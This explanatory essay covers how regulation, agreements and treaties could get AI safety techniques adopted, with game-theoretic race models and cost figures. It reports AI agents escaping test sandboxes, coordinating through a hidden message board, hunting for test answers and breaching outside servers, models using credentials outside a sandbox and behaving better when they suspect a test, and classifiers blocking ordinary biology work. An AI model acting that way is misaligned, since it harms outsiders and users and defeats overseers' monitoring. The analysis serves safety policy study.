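# How regulation, company agreements and treaties could get AI safety techniques adopted

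## Why might a safety technique that works go unused?

AI safety techniques are practices that lower the risk from an AI system. Developers can filter the data a model learns from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which filtering kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Developers can also use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out on its way to an answer and alerts staff when that reasoning turns to something dangerous. Another option is to delay training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put off its next big training run by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend), according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

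Whether a safety technique gets used is mostly up to managers at the companies that build AI models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most risk management of this sort is still voluntary. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make the decisions with the highest stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses the British and South Korean governments' 2024 definition of a frontier system, which is one that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced systems in existence.

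That wording is too loose for a statute, so some rules use a compute threshold, which applies the rule only above a set amount of training computation. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, for example, would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such thresholds become outdated. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computation over time, and eventually wants to define the threshold by capability.

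### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They were supposed to be confined to isolated virtual computers with no internet access, but they got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately used an internal software server as a message board, shared ways of reaching the internet, and searched other companies' machines for the answers to their test. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and code, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed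 suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its part two days later. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which its models entered outsiders' systems during tests, and Meta has disclosed an incident too, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies then signed a petition asking the US government to help slow automated AI development, and a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit the industry, accusing the two of "gambling with our lives" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that a swarm as misaligned as the one at Hugging Face but more capable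 could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. President Trump refused a slowdown but signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies at the end of the month. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the vote, and notes that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. The president can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives.

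### The safety tax

The Hugging Face breach is a useful example because OpenAI already had a technique that would probably have caught it. The company was running chain-of-thought monitors on many of its frontier training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that its monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That finding calls for some caution because it is OpenAI's own assessment of the system it had in August, after the breach, which may be better than the one it had in July. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the same test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

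OpenAI says these protections were off because it had loosened safeguards to find out what the models could do. That is a decent reason to remove anything that makes a model hold back, but a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor, which can observe a model without interfering.

Any safety technique might go unused partly because of the money, time or performance a developer gives up by using it. This sacrifice is called the safety tax (or alignment tax). *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition, the extra cost of deploying an aligned system over an equivalent unaligned one. Real techniques fall between two extremes. At one, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to refuse. At the other, which LessWrong's *alignment tax* labels "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so a developer can only choose between an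 unaligned system and none.

Machine learning researchers often use the term more narrowly, for the general ability that a model loses through safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one study in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation and reading comprehension, and another in which better safety scores came with larger losses in other abilities. Safety measures can also take money and time. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff onto security and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold, which it says brought significant cost and delay. Monitoring takes computing power as well.

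Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax, which EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises. Researchers can lower the tax, or somebody can get developers to bear it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tries to lower it by adding synthetic text to a model's existing training data, which requires no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to add and reduce capability very little. That seems right, but even such a technique can go unused if the company adopting it gets little in return.

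### Why a company might not pay

Companies don't neglect safety by default, because unsafe products sell badly and a serious failure brings public anger, regulation and expense. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues this well, using the example of a house-cleaning robot. If nobody could build one that reliably avoided killing the cat, we should expect the robots to sell poorly, and so few cats to die. We therefore need to explain the cases where these pressures fail, which can happen in four ways.

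**Externality.** An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who decide to run the risk. Someone who heats a house with wet wood, for example, saves on fuel while the neighbours breathe the smoke. Bengio and colleagues describe AI as a typical market failure because developers' costs don't include all the harm their products do to society. Their example is a system that lets people make intimate images of someone without consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. The incentive to prevent harm is even weaker when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

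Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and prevents $60 million of expected harm. Society should want it, but if the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, the measure saves the developer just $6 million. A manager who considers only the company's finances will turn it down. The same manager would adopt it if the developer's share of the harm were more than one sixth.

Liability and taxation are the ways to raise that share. Liability makes a developer compensate victims afterwards, while a Pigouvian tax charges in advance, in proportion to the harm imposed on others. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) proposes such a tax with the formula T = RM, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its degree of misalignment, from 0 to 1. The tax would therefore range from nothing for a perfectly aligned system to all the revenue from a wholly misaligned one. The paper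 presents this as practically computable, which looks optimistic, given that Bengio and colleagues find current tests unreliable even at showing how models tend to behave. Courts would also often struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firm that built the application and the person using it.

**Race.** A developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less careful competitor, as Bengio and colleagues observe. Competing developers may therefore all skip the extra testing, even if they would all prefer to do it. In the example above, $5 million of lost sales would raise the full cost of the measure to $15 million, so it would pay for itself only if the developer bore at least a quarter of the harm. A common rule, or an agreement among the competitors, would largely remove those lost sales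 by requiring every rival to adopt the same measure.

Governments are also racing each other to develop AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's reply to the proposed slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese development.

Competition can also encourage companies to adopt safety techniques. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the mechanism but objects that a company that leads in order to set an example also speeds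 everyone up, and that the standard Anthropic aims for is still far too low. Amodei concedes the first point. His evidence is also anecdotal, and he runs the strategy himself. Determining how strongly competition raises or lowers safety requires formal models and data.

**Hidden information.** Recruits and customers can't reward a safety practice they don't know about. A restaurant owner, for example, can't charge extra for a spotless kitchen that diners can't see, unless an inspector posts a grade in the window. AI developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that much of this is never made public. Some of this secrecy legitimately protects trade secrets and security. Outsiders can't easily check by repeating the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars,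 a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Disclosure rules and audits are the tools for addressing this problem, and the 2026 incidents show why people want them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It adds that uncertainty about what the law requires may be partly to blame. Information can also fail to reach the people who need it inside a company. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that early signals could have led it to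 respond sooner.

A safety technique that works may go unused because a company can abandon its promise to use it. A policy that suits a company while it leads the market may seem too burdensome once a rival catches up, and the company can rewrite a policy it wrote itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the executives signed on 29 September, calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, gives Amodei's view that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

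The remedy is a commitment that its maker can't withdraw, which means binding law within a country and a treaty between countries. Amodei's figures suggest how much difference this could make. He wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. One would expect roughly this from a company that takes the risk seriously but has competitors, although Anthropic may have other reasons for starting small. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

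### From reasons to levers

The reasons and levers match only roughly, because the levers depend on one another. A victim who sues needs evidence, which often has to come from an earlier disclosure or audit. Competitors who agree to slow down need a way to check on each other. Amodei wants regulation on top of existing liability and thinks neither is enough alone, and thezvi agrees with him on this despite disagreeing about much else.

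Regulation, company agreements and treaties also have drawbacks. Rules can delay useful products, and a badly designed one can add paperwork without making anything safer. Legislatures take years to pass major laws, while the best models improve from month to month, so a rule may be out of date by the time it applies. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well existing risk management practices work in the real world.

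## What do safety measures cost the companies that adopt them?

Whether a safety technique needs a law depends a lot on the size of its safety tax, which can take the form of extra computation, lost model abilities, worse service to customers, or delay. The size varies enormously. One of Anthropic's measures adds about 1% to its computing bill, while another helped keep its best model off the general market for about two months.

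### Computation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that read conversations with Claude and block those that would help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. The 2026 version adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

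Most of the saving comes from not running a full classifier on every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first check, called a probe, that takes little compute. Claude computes many internal numbers as it writes, and the probe is a simple formula that turns them into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. On a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. An exchange goes to a full classifier only if the probe's score is high, which happened with about 5.5% of traffic. The new system was also harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, roughly a quarter of the old system's rate.

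How much refusals fell is less clear. Anthropic reports that the share of harmless queries refused fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Anthropic had found in 2025 that the 0.38% was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old system on real traffic, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third.

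Cunningham and colleagues write that the old overhead and refusal rate "limited the deployment viability" of the 2025 system, so a 24% overhead was a problem even for the company that invented the technique. An extra 1% is much easier to accept. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the company's top public model at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 in June, and the classifiers' overhead is small compared with that 20% price cut.

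In the earlier example of a $10 million measure that prevents $60 million of harm, a saving in the same proportion would cut the cost to about $420,000. The measure would then pay for itself if the developer bore just 0.7% of the harm, rather than a sixth. If the developer also lost $5 million of sales to a less careful rival, which cheaper computation wouldn't prevent, it would have to bear about 9%.

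The 1% figure also leaves out the cost of developing the system, which included more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past its defenses. Anthropic paid that cost once and published the method, so competitors can copy it for much less. OpenAI already runs a similar two-stage system, in which a light filter first picks out conversations about biology. For a technique this cheap, publication plus some public research money or a tax credit might be enough to get companies to adopt it.

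### Lost capability

Classifiers do little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, therefore tried to keep its Kimi K3.1 Pro from learning some dangerous skills. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, which gives an estimate of how much the filtering reduced this ability.

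That is a loss of about a tenth, and Moonshot says the model kept its general coding skills. The filtering also didn't add much safety. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the predecessor's score as 33%, so the filtered model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That left plenty of room for improvement, because a joint test in July by the British and American governments' AI institutes had found the predecessor well behind the best models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

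AI models that are good at hacking have legitimate buyers, because finding a vulnerability is the first step in fixing it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has worked with Anthropic all year to find bugs in it. He says the newest model roughly doubled its predecessor's metrics for finding vulnerabilities. A company that filters this skill out of its models gives up some of that market, and most of the benefit of filtering goes to people who would otherwise have been hacked, few of whom are its customers.

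Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability anyway. China proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware only a week before the launch, too late to have prompted the filtering, although Moonshot may have seen them coming. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observes that most of the company's launch post lists benchmark gains, and calls its frank section on reducing hacking ability unusual. Moonshot evidently thought that advertising the reduction would not harm its reputation.

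### Refused and degraded service

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This is milder than a refusal, and it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

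That average is misleading for biologists, because at launch the weaker model took over most requests about biology and chemistry. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Constitutional Classifiers flag about one query in 2,000. Similar technology got in the way much more here, mostly because Anthropic was blocking far more topics. It had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It expanded the restrictions because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. The burden of a technique can therefore grow even while engineers make it more efficient. As models improve, more subjects become dangerous, and the blocked answers would be more valuable to customers.

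Some customers did object. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes this as a major criticism from developers. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but Anthropic acted as if the complaint was common. It cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in August. In September, version 5.1 brought some users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, and in November version 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60%. If the two cybersecurity figures are comparable, about 16% of the original interventions remain.

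Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. That could well be true, since a better classifier blocks fewer harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones. But the number of blocks would also fall if managers had loosened the standard, so outsiders can't tell from that number alone whether the safeguards are as robust.

Anthropic also tried degrading the service without notifying users. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, and that a backlash began within hours of the launch, once readers found the policy in a 319-page safety document. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, according to a WIRED report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Hidden limits can appeal to a company because customers don't complain about what they don't notice, but customers who discover them have reason to question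 the other answers they received.

### Delay

Anthropic could have released Fable 5 to the public sooner. In April it had a model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* attributes that decision to the model's hacking ability. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Getting to that point took about two months.

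Two months is a long time in a market where Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with version 5.1 after 84 days, and 5.1 with 5.2 after another 69. But some of the wait may have had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic was still short of computing capacity in June, when it intended to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks, so it might have struggled to serve everyone in April. It also had some income from the restricted model, which cost more than twice as much as Fable 5.

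Anthropic says that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much more precise would have added "weeks or months" to the wait for general access. The company instead launched the model with a crude biology classifier, which it refined afterwards. In effect, biologists got bad service so that programmers could have the model in June. Developers can often trade one kind of burden for another in this way, and a rule that measures only one kind will miss the trade.

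A 1% computing overhead burdens a company about equally whether or not its competitors bear it too, but a two-month wait sets a company back much more if its competitors don't also wait. Companies sometimes delay alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some training this year, but long delays probably need a rule or agreement that covers all the leading developers.

### Readable reasoning

Some techniques cost companies little today but may cost more later. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for dangerous plans, works only if that reasoning is readable. In 2025 researchers from several AI companies and outside groups proposed that developers keep it readable, even where another design would be more efficient.

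Keeping a model's reasoning readable is a small burden while models reason in ordinary words anyway. The burden could grow in two ways. First, words carry less information than a model's internal numbers, so a model that passed those numbers directly from one step of reasoning to the next might get more done with the same computation. Second, training can accidentally make reasoning less readable. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, nothing keeps its reasoning in plain English, and it may drift into shorthand that people can't read.

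Suppose an AI design with unreadable reasoning gave equally good answers for 30% less computation. A developer that refused to switch would give up a large advantage. Its engineers could still use written reasoning to find faults, but much of the benefit would go to outsiders. In July, for example, a working monitor at OpenAI would mainly have protected Hugging Face.

A promise to keep a model's reasoning readable is easy to make now, while no one has a more efficient design to give up, but will be hard to keep once someone does. This is an argument for agreeing on a common rule early. The main objection is that a rule written around today's models could outlaw a better design, including one that people could monitor in some other way. Requiring that outsiders be able to monitor a model, by whatever method, would partly avoid that problem.

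### Alignment windfalls

Some people who work on AI safety think talk of a tax is misleading, because safety work often pays for itself. They call such work an "alignment windfall", meaning an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months.

Their best example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The alignment researcher Jan Leike estimated that this training made up 5–20% of the total cost of an early OpenAI model. It can make a model worse at some tasks, such as translation, but it makes the model much more pleasant and useful to talk to. The major developers all adopted it, though no law required it.

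Advocates also point to the price of solar panels, which fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 today with decades of public support. That makes solar a better argument for subsidising safety research than for leaving it to the market.

A business that runs an agent on its own systems will pay for one that respects its permissions, so this kind of safety can help sell the product. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, while the models kept getting better at finding bugs. Some of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they suspect a test, because Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often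 than earlier Claude models did.

Fable 5's distillation classifier is a windfall too, since it helps stop competitors from copying Anthropic's product.

The biology classifier makes Fable 5 refuse to help design a virus. A customer who asks about a blood test gains nothing from that refusal and may get a worse answer because of the classifier. The people it protects are members of the public, who will mostly never know. Because customers notice the worse answers but not the protection, the market pushes the company to weaken the safeguard. Anthropic adopted it anyway, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial disadvantage to protect other people, whether from conviction or from fear of a scandal, but its competitors may not all do the same.

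Another limit of windfalls is that customers reward the behaviour they can see, just as human feedback rewards answers that look good to the person rating them. A model could please both customers and raters and still fail in a rare and terrible way. Windfalls may also bring more powerful models sooner by making models easier to sell. They are still worth looking for, because companies don't have to be forced to adopt measures that make them money.

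| Technique | Measured or likely cost | Who mainly benefits | Would a typical company adopt it unprompted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on human feedback | 5–20% of the cost of an early model | Customers | Yes |
| Keeping agents inside their permissions | Unclear, probably modest | Customers and outsiders | Mostly |
| Narrow misuse classifiers (2026 version) | About 1% more computation; 0.05% of queries refused | The public | Probably, now that they are cheap |
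| Filtering hacking data from training | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Potential victims of hacking | Sometimes; Moonshot did |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Under 5% of sessions, but most biology requests at launch | The public | Only a cautious one, and customers will push back |
| Delaying release until safeguards are ready | About two months for Anthropic's first Mythos-class model | The public | Rarely, if rivals are close |
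| Keeping reasoning readable | Little now, perhaps a lot later | The developer and the public | Yes now, doubtful later |

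## How does competition change how much safety companies choose?

A company that adopts a safety measure earns less if its rival doesn't adopt it too. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to adopt the same measure. If both adopt it, each earns 50. If only one company does, that company earns 20, while the other gets to market sooner and earns 70. If both skip it, neither gets ahead, accidents are more common, and each earns 30.

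| What one company earns | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company adopts | 50 | 20 |
| Company skips | 70 | 30 |

A company earns 20 more by skipping the measure if its rival adopts it, and 10 more if its rival also skips it. Both companies therefore skip it, and each earns 30 instead of the 50 it would have earned if both had adopted it, even though neither is reckless or wrong about the risk. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. They call the result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

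An expected penalty above 20 for skipping makes adopting the best choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a regulator that catches one in four companies that skip needs a fine above 80. If the expected penalty is only 15, a company still earns more by skipping when its rival adopts (55 instead of 50), but earns more by adopting when its rival skips (20 instead of 15). We should then expect one company to adopt and the other to skip.

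Companies also compete repeatedly, because they release new models every few months. Suppose each company adopts the measure until it catches the other skipping it, and then skips it forever. A company that cheats gains 20 now and loses 20 in every later round, so it does better by adopting if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. Slow detection makes cooperation harder, because if cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the company must value each round at least about 71% as much as the one before.

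People dispute whether AI development really has these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that the usual case for racing to AGI (AI that matches people at most kinds of work) describes a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If skipping safety against a careful rival earned 45 rather than 70, two careful companies would have no reason to change. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the payoffs, and economists have built several models to derive them.

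### Trading safety for speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the paper's model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

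Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a successful rival is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When none of the n teams knows anything about anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in a team's safety level s raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. If μ and e are both 1, the probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers those figures to zero and 60%.

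Disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. Teams that learn they are nearly equal in capability cut safety sharply, because a small cut can decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

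The result that revealing capabilities raises risk counts against disclosure rules, but it depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead wins the race outright. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, assume instead that a lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They find that revealing capabilities can raise the risk but can also lower it, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Races in which small leads matter more are usually more dangerous.

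Armstrong's teams also choose their safety level only once. A real company can watch its rivals and respond.

### When companies can watch each other

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would rather slow down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study what would make that possible. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. Advancing the frontier also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

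If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs its own gain. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% but carry a 4% chance of disaster. The firm stops because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. Both would have been better off stopping earlier, because each ignores the profits that its progress takes from the other.

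Firms may never stop racing if each is slow to learn what the other has done. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In the simplest version of the model, racing forever is an equilibrium when news arrives at a rate below rα/(λ − α + β). Here r is the rate at which firms discount the future, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and λ is the rate at which disaster strikes. With the paper's example values (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1), news would have to take more than 15 periods to arrive on average. Both firms might then race until disaster struck, as it eventually would. With faster news they always stop, and the sooner each learns what the other has done, the less they overshoot.

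Faster news can also do harm when firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, since a sensible rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped, and if both wait, both keep racing. In one example from *Racing to Ruin*, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being sensible. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods or less than about 0.6, but not in between. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore backfire, although the range comes from invented numbers.

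Assuming that a firm that stops can never restart gives it an unusually strong reason not to stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops that assumption and lets two firms choose any speed from a full pause to a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so even if that firm pauses, the danger remains until safety research catches up.

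What happens depends on the "effective hazard", one number that sums up the risk of racing from a point where capabilities and safety are level. Using α and β as before, there are three regions:

| Effective hazard | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable, and racing in all circumstances is not |

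So self-interested firms can pace themselves without a government if the danger to their own profits is large enough. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and a constant hazard of 0.3 leads to a race. If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard would lead to pacing. A firm gives up little by waiting for safety research that advances nearly as fast as capabilities can, which is a good argument for funding that research. This argument doesn't appear in the simple two-company example.

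An agreement matters most in the middle region, where both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, the leader keeps racing because slowing down while its rival races would lower its earnings, though only by about 1.5%.

Even in the top region, a leader that starts too far ahead of safety research keeps going, because the research would take too long to catch up. This caveat looks important now, since the incidents of 2026 make it hard to claim that safety research has kept up with the best models.

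Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not see their progress right away. When *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* adds a delay before rivals can see a company's progress, the low region still rules out pacing and the high region still allows it. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. If companies doing safety research advance at half of top speed, one that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, but nobody has measured how short it would need to be.

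*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker conclusion that companies race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This makes sense if a company expects its rival to deploy regardless. Holding back then gives it little protection, so a larger catastrophe doesn't make holding back more attractive. Holding back is a better option for Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because a rival may respond by holding back too.

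### How large the effect could be

None of these models gives a length of time that a policymaker could use, but Gan (2026) tries to in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Moving slowly gives safety research more time, but also means spending longer with dangerous models.

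Two forces make the companies go too fast. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each considers only its own share of the danger that its speed adds.

Gan then calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. The required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies and a discount rate of 0.25%, the first term is 0.75%. The second term, which comes from the race to win the prize, adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a common rule that bound all three companies, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction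 of just 0.25%, because no company falls behind the others if they all wait.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at each rival | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
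| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These inputs are illustrative, as Gan says. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The top row therefore shows his assumption, and the model's results start in the second row.

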